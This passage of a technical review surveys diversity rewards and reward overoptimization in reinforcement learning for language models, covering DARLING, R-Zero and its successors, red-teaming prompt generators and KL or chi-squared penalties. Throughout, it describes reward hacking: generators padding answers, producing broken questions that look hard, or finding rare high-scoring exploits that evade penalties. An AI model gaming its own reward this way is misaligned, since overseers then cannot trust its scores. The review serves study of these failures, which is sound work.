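The effect of a zero reward depends on the training algorithm. Gummesson Svensson, Tyrchan and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design*, give the loss that REINVENT uses:

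$$L(y)=\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\sigma R(y)-\log\pi(y)\big)^2$$

For a given molecule, this loss is zero when π(y) equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sigma R(y)}$, which is the optimum π* with β = 1/σ, apart from the constant Z. When the filter sets the reward to zero, the target becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the filter pulls an exhausted scaffold back toward its original probability but doesn't ban it. A scaffold that was common before training may therefore keep appearing. In GRPO without a KL penalty, an output with zero reward keeps losing probability as long as other outputs in its group get higher rewards.

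Gummesson Svensson and colleagues compared REINVENT's algorithm with four others on a search for molecules predicted to act on a dopamine receptor. They conclude that when structural diversity matters, each update should include low-scoring molecules as well as the best ones. One reason is that a filter gives low scores to new copies of exhausted scaffolds, and a generator that never trained on those copies would have no direct signal to stop making them. Reusing high-, medium- and low-scoring molecules from earlier rounds also showed potential to increase diversity and the number of active molecules, though this may require a longer period of exploration.

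### Multiplying quality by difference in meaning

Text has no scaffolds, so a program has to decide when two answers are of the same kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on human judgments to do this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, their scores are multiplied by 2/3, while the other two jokes keep their full scores.

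Like inverse probability scaling, the product provides a training signal even when every answer is correct. In the earlier group with six copies of answer A and two of answer B, each A would receive a reward of 2/7 and each B 6/7, so the update would favor B.

A short calculation suggests why a diversity term need not lower quality. A kind of answer with quality r and probability p gets an average reward of r(1 − p), because another answer is of a different kind with probability 1 − p. Without a KL penalty, average updates settle where all remaining kinds get the same average reward. If ten kinds have quality 1, each settles at a probability of 10% and gets 0.9. An eleventh kind with quality 0.8 gets at most 0.8, so it disappears. Sampling in proportion to reward would give it a probability of about 7%.

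Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real conversations and scored quality with a learned reward model. The table compares the Llama models on general requests, creative writing and a test that counts distinct answers to the same prompt.

| Model and training | Win rate on general requests (%) | Creative-writing rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 31.9 | 636 | 5.28 |
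| 8B, GRPO | 48.7 | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2 | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before | 44.6 | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3 | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4 | 1531 | 4.26 |

Other language models judged quality, so the quality gains don't come directly from the trained reward. The count of distinct answers is a less independent measure, because the test's classifier and DARLING's classifier were trained on the same human judgments. DARLING also did not beat GRPO on a set of hard prompts, where the 8B model won 31.1% of comparisons after DARLING and 33.9% after GRPO, a difference within the margin of error.

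Much of DARLING's variety depended on a second change, dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division, the 8B model gave 3.35 distinct answers instead of 5.49. Dropping it from ordinary GRPO raised the count only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the diversity term and the change in normalization worked much better together than separately.

Multiplying quality by diversity mattered less. When Li and colleagues put the two on the same scale and added them instead, the 8B model gave 5.23 distinct answers and won 53.2% of comparisons on general requests. They preferred the product mainly because it needs no weight to balance the two.

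On competition math, the quality score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 23.4% accuracy on a single attempt after GRPO and 26.9% after DARLING. Its pass@128 was 53.4% after GRPO and 61.0% after DARLING. With the 14B model, DARLING's advantage was 1.9 points on a single attempt and 10.2 points in pass@128. Pass@128 is a useful check because it measures correct answers without using the diversity classifier.

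Other projects now use similar rewards. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a version that can also multiply the reward by a factor for differing from a reference set of responses. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards differences in genre, style and tone alongside a quality score.

### Scoring a set of answers together

DARLING gives a wrong answer nothing, even if it tries a promising new method. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to encourage such attempts, so they scored sets:

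$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(y_i)\right)d(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

All members of a set get the same advantage, so a new method can be reinforced before it has produced a correct answer. Suppose a set's score is the fraction of its answers that are correct times its diversity, and diversity is the number of different methods divided by the size of the set. Four correct answers that use one method score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Replacing one of them with a wrong answer that tries a new method raises the score to 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375.

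A diversity term can reward a generator for trying a new method even if that method never works. Suppose one method always succeeds, another always fails, and answers are scored in sets of four. If the generator uses the successful method with probability u, its expected score is $(2u-u^4)/4$. This is highest at u ≈ 0.79, so the generator that maximizes the score fails 21% of the time. The incentive to fail is weaker when several methods work, because the generator can then vary its methods and still answer correctly.

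Hamid and colleagues first tested the idea on small networks that move through grids of rooms. In a task of picking up objects, the success rate was 63% with the set objective, compared with 33% with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 40% with REINFORCE, a simpler one. A bonus for rarely tried actions raised REINFORCE's success rate in all five tasks, to 56% in this one, but lowered PPO's in four. With the bonus, REINFORCE roughly matched the set objective in two tasks.

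In another task, a model had to name triangles in a graph it had learned. Training with the set objective produced more distinct triangles than training with PPO, but a slightly smaller share of the outputs were valid. The calculation with two methods predicts this kind of tradeoff.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted the objective to language models. The generator writes a group of answers to each problem, and another language model sorts them by reasoning strategy. The program then forms many overlapping sets from the same answers, which avoids generating new answers for every set. Each answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

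The experiments compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Base on math: ordinary GRPO, GRPO plus a bonus for rare strategies, and the set objective. The first two fell behind the untrained model once each model had about 32 attempts per problem. The set objective improved pass@k by up to 20%. During training, the number of different strategies among correct answers fell with ordinary GRPO, stayed level with the bonus and rose with the set objective. The same language model sorted the answers for training and for this count, but the pass@k results don't depend on its judgment.

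SetPO also measures the variety of a group as a whole, but it gives each answer separate credit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO* (a different team from DARLING's), first compute each answer's average similarity $m_i$ to the others. The diversity of a group S and the credit for answer i are

$$D(S)=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log(1+m_i),\qquad s_i=D(S)-D(S\setminus\{i\})$$

An answer's credit, $s_i$, is the amount of diversity the group would lose without that answer. SetPO adds $\lambda s_i$ to the ordinary advantage, after normalization.

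With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SetPO raised GRPO's average accuracy on six math tests from 47.2% to 52.8%. It beat two newer methods related to GRPO by less, 2.7 and 2.1 points. In a game where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, the number of problems with at least two different correct solutions rose from 351 to 415. That count overstates the variety of ideas, since the paper's example of seven solutions contains only two basic strategies, and the rest come from reordering or changing signs.

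### How large should the bonus be?

An added term needs a weight, and both extremes defeat its purpose. Suppose there are two good answers, with qualities of 1 and 0.95, and countless useless ones with quality 0. Each kind also earns a bonus of λ(1 − p), where p is its probability. Without a KL penalty, average updates settle at these shares:

| Weight λ | Best answer (%) | Other good answer (%) | Useless answers (%) |
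|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 19 | 61 |

At or below 0.05, the diversity bonus is too small to offset the small difference in quality, so it doesn't change the final collapse. Above about 1.95, an answer earns more reward for being unlike the others than for being good. The safe range is wide only because the scorer gives good answers much higher scores than useless ones. If it gave useless answers 0.8, the upper limit would fall to about 0.35.

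A weight can also lose its effect during training. Orney and colleagues show that with an added bonus, a wrong but unusual answer gains probability only if

$$\lambda\,(d-\bar d)>p$$

where $\bar d$ is the average diversity score and p is now the generator's success rate. With λ = 0.5, this becomes impossible once more than half the answers are correct. The bonus can still redistribute probability among correct answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies it in all-correct groups.

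SetPO adds its term after that division, so the term stays small. In a group with five identical answers and one completely different one, the different answer gets a credit of 0.20 and each of the others gets −0.04. The main GRPO experiments used a weight of 0.05, which reduces these credits to 0.010 and −0.002. By comparison, a single correct answer in a group of six has an ordinary advantage of 2.24. The term can therefore matter mainly when all answers are correct or all are wrong, which makes its 5.6-point improvement in average accuracy surprising.

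Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments, but they warn that novelty rewards can dominate training and that the right weights may depend on the model and task. Multiplying the reward terms removes the need for a weight, but a generator can still raise its diversity score by adding something odd to a good answer. In one test, Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On math problems, the generator often added text in other languages or remarks about how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% they obtained with no diversity term.

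## Can a generator satisfy a diversity term without becoming more varied?

A generator can score well on a diversity term while repeating itself if the term doesn't measure that kind of repetition. The best-documented case is self-play training, in which one language model writes questions and another learns by solving them. The second model needs questions that exercise different skills, so unmeasured repetition can limit its test scores.

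### A reward for questions that are hard and new

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model and no human-written problems. One copy, the generator, writes math questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question ten times. There is no answer key, so the most common answer counts as correct. The most useful questions are those on which about half of the solver's answers match the most common one, because the solver is then unsure but not guessing at random.

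A reward for difficulty alone gives a generator little reason to vary its questions. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the generator 1 point whenever the solver's answers neither all agree nor all differ. A generator could earn that point repeatedly with the same question until the solver learned to answer it consistently.

R-Zero therefore subtracts a penalty for repetition. In the form that later papers use, a question q in a batch of B questions earns

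$$R(q)=\min(s,\,1-s)-\frac{|C(q)|}{B}$$

where C(q) is the cluster of questions in the batch whose wording resembles q's. The distance between two questions is 1 minus their BLEU score, and the program merges clusters while the average distance between them is below 0.5.

Suppose a batch consists of eight copies of one problem, reworded so thoroughly that they share few word sequences, and the solver's answers to each agree half the time. The program finds eight clusters of one question, so each copy earns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If it grouped questions by the method needed to solve them, it would find one cluster of eight, and each copy would earn 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. (The original paper doubles the first term and raises negative totals to zero, which gives 0.875 and 0.)

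GRPO responds only to differences in reward, so clustering by wording does harm when the generator produces something new. Suppose seven of the eight questions are copies of one problem in different wording, and the eighth is a different problem of equal difficulty. If clusters are based on wording, all eight earn 0.375, so every advantage is zero and training does not favor the new problem. If clusters are based on method, the copies earn −0.375 and the new problem earns 0.375. If the eight questions form one group, their advantages are then −0.38 and +2.65, and training strongly favors the new problem.

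The word-based penalty still helped. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven math tests fell from 49.07 to 45.76. But with self-play, this model peaked after three rounds of training and then got worse, and smaller models peaked sooner. Other projects, including *Learning What to Practice* (2026), have kept the penalty.

### The penalty falls while repetition rises

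Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, tracked R-Zero's questions from round to round. The repetition penalty fell steadily, which would normally suggest more variety, but the methods needed to solve the questions became more repetitive, both within each round and compared with earlier rounds. They call this the diversity illusion.

As a further check, they showed GPT-4o each new question beside the three most similar earlier questions. The share it judged duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Those levels are probably too high, because the instructions told GPT-4o to choose "duplicate" when in doubt or whenever two problems used the same technique, such as modular arithmetic. Some of the rise may reflect the growing number of past questions, which makes a close match easier to find.

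In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the clustering. They had another language model sort samples of 200 R-Zero questions by mathematical setup and task. The five most common types made up 17% of the questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. In one fifth-round sample, R-Zero's clustering split the largest type into 22 clusters.

Suppose a familiar type of question earns 0.45 for difficulty, and new types earn 0.35. If the clustering puts all the familiar questions in one cluster, their penalty equals their share of the batch, so they lose their advantage once they make up 10% of it. If they are instead split evenly across 22 clusters, the penalty can never exceed 1/22, or about 0.045, and the familiar type still earns more reward than new types even when it fills the whole batch.

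Rewording a question does not always avoid the penalty. Li, He and colleagues print three versions of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent, and argue that a measure of word overlap would treat them as different. But the BLEU score between the version that begins "Find the number of ways" and the one that begins "How many ways can you" is about 0.63, so R-Zero would have put them in one cluster if they had appeared in the same batch. They avoided the penalty because they came from different rounds, which R-Zero never compares.

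Another of their examples better illustrates what word overlap misses. One question asks how many ways there are to paint 10 houses in a row with three colors. In the other, a mayor assigns 10 colors to 20 numbered houses. Neighboring houses must differ in color in both questions, so the same counting method solves them.

Comparing questions only within a batch also permits mode cycling, in which the generator leaves a type of question and later returns to it without penalty. GPT-4o's duplicate rates don't show whether a generator returned to old types or never left them. In either case, the solver repeats earlier practice, and the penalty doesn't account for this repetition.

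### Remembering past questions and comparing solutions

R-Diverse, the method that Li, He and colleagues propose, addresses both weaknesses. It stores a vector for every past question of suitable difficulty and compares each new question with the whole store. If $m_{\max}$ is the similarity to the closest stored question and $m_{\text{mean}}$ the average similarity to all of them, the extra penalty is

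$$P=\tfrac12\max(0,\;m_{\max}-0.5)+\tfrac12\max(0,\;m_{\text{mean}}-0.25)$$

A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 receives a penalty of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is half of the highest possible reward for difficulty. The first part penalizes copies of a single question, and the second penalizes questions that resemble many others, even if they copy none of them exactly. The solver also gets 30% of its training questions from the store, which helps it retain what it learned earlier.

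To compare solution methods instead of wording, R-Diverse has a coding model write a short Python program that solves each question. The program contains no comments, uses neutral variable names such as x and y, and lists the problem's numbers separately from the steps. A second model converts the program into a vector. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and motorcycles both become a pair of linear equations, so their vectors are close.

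The table shows average scores on seven math tests for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | Before | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse, 4B | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, 8B | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse improved in every round, while R-Zero lost most of its gain on the smaller model. GPT-4o's duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53% with R-Diverse, even though the store of past questions kept growing. On the 4B model, the final score fell from 52.6 to 49.6 without the memory and to 50.5 without the comparison by program.

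Li, Huang and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when they reimplemented R-Diverse from its published description and compared each method's best result over five rounds. On the same 4B model, R-Diverse scored 49.8 and R-Zero 49.1, a lead of 0.7 points instead of 3.5. They were testing R-Diverse as a rival to their own method, and their version may have missed details that matter. Comparing best results also ignores R-Zero's later decline, which R-Diverse was meant to prevent.

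The solution program is itself a proxy, and a generator could exploit it. The generator could add a trivial last step to a familiar problem, such as summing the answer's digits, which changes the program without teaching the solver much. A confused question might also pass as new, because the coding model has instructions to guess the intended logic and write a program anyway. The measure can also miss real differences between questions. Many questions that ask for the smallest number with some property become similar loops that test one number after another, though solving them by hand takes quite different ideas.

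These failures are possible but have not been observed. R-Diverse's repetition scores would be poor at detecting them because the scores use the same program vectors as the reward. Li, He and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach may not suit subjects that are hard to express as code.

### Broken questions that look difficult

A generator can easily produce text unlike everything else by writing nonsense, so Hong and colleagues kept a penalty against gibberish alongside their novelty rewards. R-Zero rewards broken questions for a different reason. It uses disagreement among the solver's answers as a sign of suitable difficulty, but the answers also tend to disagree when a question contradicts itself or leaves out a condition.

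Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol check 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. To select useful questions, R-Zero then keeps only those on which the solver's agreement is moderate. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid, so the filter favored invalid ones.

They also tested whether this hurts the solver. They took 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and made a second set in which GPT-5.6-Sol repaired the invalid ones while changing their difficulty as little as possible. A solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 on the math tests, compared with 46.5 for one trained on the original set.

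Their method, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. It then penalizes the generator when most of the solver's responses reject a question, and it gives repeated question types no reward. Over ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero fell to 34.6, well below the untrained model's 46.2, while R-Quest finished at 51.9. Without the validity check, R-Quest collapsed in the later rounds. Without the novelty check, it declined less and stayed above the untrained model. In these runs, invalid questions did more lasting damage than repetition, and a better diversity term alone would not have prevented the collapse.

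### Suggestions about things that are not in the picture

A generator can also make its outputs differ by adding irrelevant content. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for Alibaba's Qwen app that takes an image a user has just made and suggests six further edits. Reinforcement learning on predicted clicks, with safeguards for format, length and closeness to the original model, raised the redundancy rate of the suggestions from 17.2% to 28.1%.

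Zhang and colleagues then added a diversity term equal to 1 minus the similarity of the two most similar suggestions in the list. Averaging over all 15 pairs would have penalized duplicates too little. If two suggestions were identical and every other pair had a similarity of 0.2, the average-based score would be 0.75, compared with 0.8 for a list without duplicates. The score based on the closest pair would be zero. With the new term, redundancy fell to 19.1%. Normalizing each reward separately and adjusting some weights during training reduced it further, to 11.9%.

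The weight on diversity rises automatically when too many lists are repetitive, but only up to a cap. Zhang and colleagues explain that too much pressure for diversity can make the model invent unrelated objects so that its six suggestions look different. For example, it might propose changing the color of a hat when nobody in the picture is wearing one.

They give this as a reason for the cap but report no comparison without it. With the cap, their figures show no sign of the problem. Suggestions that depended on something missing from the image made up 0.74% of the total before reinforcement learning and 0.70% afterward. This suggests that a capped diversity term can be safe, but it doesn't show how much pressure toward diversity would cause the problem.

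Suggestions that asked for something the image already showed rose from 2.26% to 3.00%. Adding a reward for consistency with the image reduced both kinds of error, to 0.42% and 0.48%, and redundancy fell to 8.8%. The generator still suggested different edits when impossible ones no longer earned reward, so variety and relevance did not conflict in this case.

### Different words in prompts that grow more alike

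A word-based measure can also miss narrowing in generators that write safety tests. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one model to write test prompts while a chatbot learned to refuse them. The generator was rewarded only for success, with no diversity term. After 24 updates, the average distance between embeddings of prompts on the same topic had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its original value in the three runs.

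In two of the runs, the spread grew before it declined, reaching 1.41 times its original value after one update in one run and 1.66 times after two updates in the other. Someone who stopped checking at that point would have concluded that training made the prompts more varied.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) then looked for the cause with three new runs of 24 updates each. One repeated the earlier setup, one kept the chatbot fixed, and one halved the generator's learning rate.

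| Run | Spread retained after 12 updates (%) | After 24 updates (%) | After 24 updates, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot also trained | 89 | 55 | 68 |
| Chatbot fixed | 50 | 52 | 57 |
| Half learning rate | 99 | 70 | 84 |

Prompts lost variety sooner when the chatbot stayed fixed, so a changing target may delay the loss. But each condition had only one run, and the first two runs diverged before the chatbot's first update, when their settings were still identical. The run that lost variety more slowly was also less successful by the end, so part of its remaining variety may reflect less progress. Prompts also grew longer during training, which accounts for some of the apparent loss of variety (last column).

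The records also suggest how a reward for success narrows the output. Tava reexamined all 72 updates from the three earlier runs and found that, in each one, the successful prompts were more alike than the prompts as a whole. In the new runs, a prompt succeeded 10 to 14 percentage points more often if the most similar prompt from the previous update had succeeded. Rewarding success therefore reinforced a narrower set of prompts, though Tava did not test this explanation directly by changing the reward.

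Tava's measure of wording, which tracked how few three-word sequences the prompts on a topic shared, showed none of this. It started at 0.95 out of 1 and stayed within 4% of that value in every run. Yet by the last four updates, between 62% and 92% of the prompts in each run began with the same four words.

The measure barely moved because a shared opening makes up so little of a prompt. Two 60-word prompts that share only a four-word opening have 2 of their 114 distinct three-word sequences in common, so they still score 0.98. A diversity term based on this measure would have been almost fully satisfied throughout, so the generator could have earned little more reward by varying its prompts.

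### Which differences should count?

A diversity term helps only where its distance measure matches the differences that matter for the task. If the distance is large between outputs that are equivalent in practice, the generator can earn reward for cosmetic changes, much as near-copies of known molecules can pass for new ones. If the distance is small between outputs that differ in a useful way, the term discourages variety the designers would want.

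R-Quest illustrates the second mistake. Its novelty check compares each question with eight others chosen at random from the batch, and a frozen copy of the original model decides whether any of them is the same type of exercise. A single match removes the reward. If a type makes up a share p of the batch, a question of that type passes with probability of about

$$(1-p)^8$$

or 43% for a share of 10% and 6% for a share of 30%. Li, Huang and colleagues also tried 16 comparisons, which lowers these figures to about 19% and 0.3%. In the fourth round, the share of questions in the five largest types fell from 30.0% to 16.8%, so by that measure the questions were more varied. But the solver did worse in all five rounds than it did with eight comparisons.

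Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that the stricter check removed harder versions of familiar exercises. A solver that can handle one constraint may still fail when a second is added, so it can learn different things from two questions of the same type. It usually learns much less from questions that differ only in their numbers. The right distance also depends on the purpose. Rewording adds nothing to a set of math problems, but it matters to someone choosing among 20 advertising slogans, which differ mostly in their wording.

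## How far do penalties, constraints and several judges help?

Adding a diversity term doesn't fix flaws in the rest of the reward. To keep a generator from exploiting those flaws, developers apply a KL penalty for drift from the reference model, cap individual reward terms or combine several judges. Some of these safeguards limit exploitation but do little to keep the output varied. A KL penalty can also leave the output almost as varied as before but fail to stop the generator from exploiting the score.

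### When more reward stops helping

Finding the point where a proxy stops tracking the true reward requires measuring the true reward, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a language model against each of them.

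The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose gold score is set to zero. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gold score returns to zero at four times the peak's divergence with best-of-n, and at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's divergence with reinforcement learning.

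Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data improved gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

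A KL penalty helped less than its wide use might suggest. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score whenever they had drifted the same distance from the starting model. The penalty made the generator settle closer to that model, much as stopping the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. Adding a length penalty did not stop this score from declining and may have made the decline worse.

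Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

$$\text{true gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the bound. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more KL divergence.

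Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the square root. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they don't show whether the rule holds when training changes the generator.

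The bound also predicts that the true reward will plateau rather than decline. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate never lowers the true reward on average. Any decline in practice must therefore come from errors in real reward models that a shortage of data alone doesn't explain.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

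Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that how well a KL penalty works depends on how often the proxy reward has very large errors. They write the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose a generator can produce only two outputs, an ordinary answer that scores 0 and an exploit that scores t, and that their true quality is equal. Training raises the exploit's probability to 1/t, so the average score is 1 for any t. The table shows the KL divergence this requires if the exploit's probability under the reference model was t⁻³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

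| Exploit's score, t | Exploit's share of the output | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, more extreme exploits require less divergence. In the last row, a penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts only 0.0013 from an average reward of 1. If the exploit's share falls a little more slowly than 1/t, for example as t⁻⁰·⁸, the average score grows without limit while the divergence still goes to zero. The true value doesn't change. In a realistic version with many ordinary answers, variety hardly changes either, because 999 outputs in 1,000 are still ordinary. A check for mode collapse would therefore find nothing wrong.

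With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty brings real gains. If V and X are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ and averages of zero, the KL-penalized optimum has

$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathbb{E}[X]=\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\beta}$$

Halving β doubles the true gain. If the variances are equal, half of the proxy's gain is real, however weak the penalty is. The true gain grows with the square root of the divergence, as it does in the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

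It never falls, however, so independent light-tailed errors can't explain their decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and they give an example of how that can matter. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the proxy is exact, except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. Those outputs get an unbiased random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre outputs with lucky errors. Quality levels off at one standard deviation above average, no matter how high the score. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but a better output within the mediocre range needs less luck to reach a given score.)

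They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for text written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for high-scoring nonsense and found a sequence so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of divergence. Doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, though a stronger search might find better exploits.

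The theorem shows that harmful low-divergence generators exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to rise together. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what it samples, and the exploit in the last row of the table began with odds of one in a billion. Bounded rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rule out the problem, but a cap can remove useful information. For example, a trading program whose reward is capped receives the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

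### A penalty that grows faster

*Correlated Proxies* recommends replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. χ² is about 10, 100 and 1,000 in the three rows of the heavy-tailed example, so it grows as the exploit becomes more extreme.

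The argument for χ² rests on a guarantee. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under the reference model, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where Δ is the change in average reward and σ the standard deviation under the reference model. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. The bound needs a finite σ, so very heavy tails still defeat it. If the exploit's original probability were t⁻¹·⁵ instead of t⁻³, χ² would shrink toward zero as well.

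In a chatbot experiment with a large reward model as the true reward, the score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 after training without a penalty. Both penalties tested prevented this drop, with a score of 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². These are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, so the case for χ² over KL in chatbots is still weak.

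The evidence is stronger for tasks with many steps, where small changes in each action can add up. In a simulator of insulin dosing, a KL penalty on the actions left the true reward at −73.4, about where it started (−72.6). A χ² penalty on the program's occupancy measure, the distribution of situations it encounters and actions it takes, raised the true reward to −47.6. Most of that gain came from comparing situations as well as actions, since a KL penalty on the same distribution reached −48.9. For a chatbot that writes one response, comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing both.

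A χ² penalty does not solve the variety problem. The optimal distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\max(0,R(y)-c)$ for some cutoff $c$. Two outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, as they do with a KL penalty, and outputs that score below the cutoff get zero probability.

### Stopping a reward term at its useful level

The terms of a composite reward can stop being useful at different points. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed giving each term a target instead of a fixed weight. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward term measured how much the generated line overlapped with the real one, and the other checked whether both had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true score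 was an average of other text measures, covering quality and diversity of wording.

When they optimized either term alone, the true score rose and then fell. They call the turning point the term's proxy point. Because the two terms are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues found the pair by fitting a surface to results from several runs. Their most successful method then solves

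$$\min_\pi\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_k]=\theta_k\ \text{ for each term } k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the target. During training, a term's weight rises while its average is below the target and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, so a term that overshoots gets pushed back down.

Moskovitz and colleagues report that this constrained method achieved a higher true score than a weighted sum, even after ten trial runs to choose the sum's weights. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that only required each term to reach its target did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent score kept rising past its useful level. Another version, which maximized the terms below upper limits, was less stable and performed worse.

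The true score combined quality and diversity, so its improvement doesn't by itself show that variety survived. In theory, the method's optimum is the reference model reweighted exponentially by the reward terms, with weights learned during training. The KL objective keeps the output spread out. Without it, a generator could meet a target of 0.7 by repeating one output that scores 0.7.

The effect of a constraint also depends on which reward term it applies to. In experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues, the constraint that led to bare guesses set a minimum for brevity but not for correctness.

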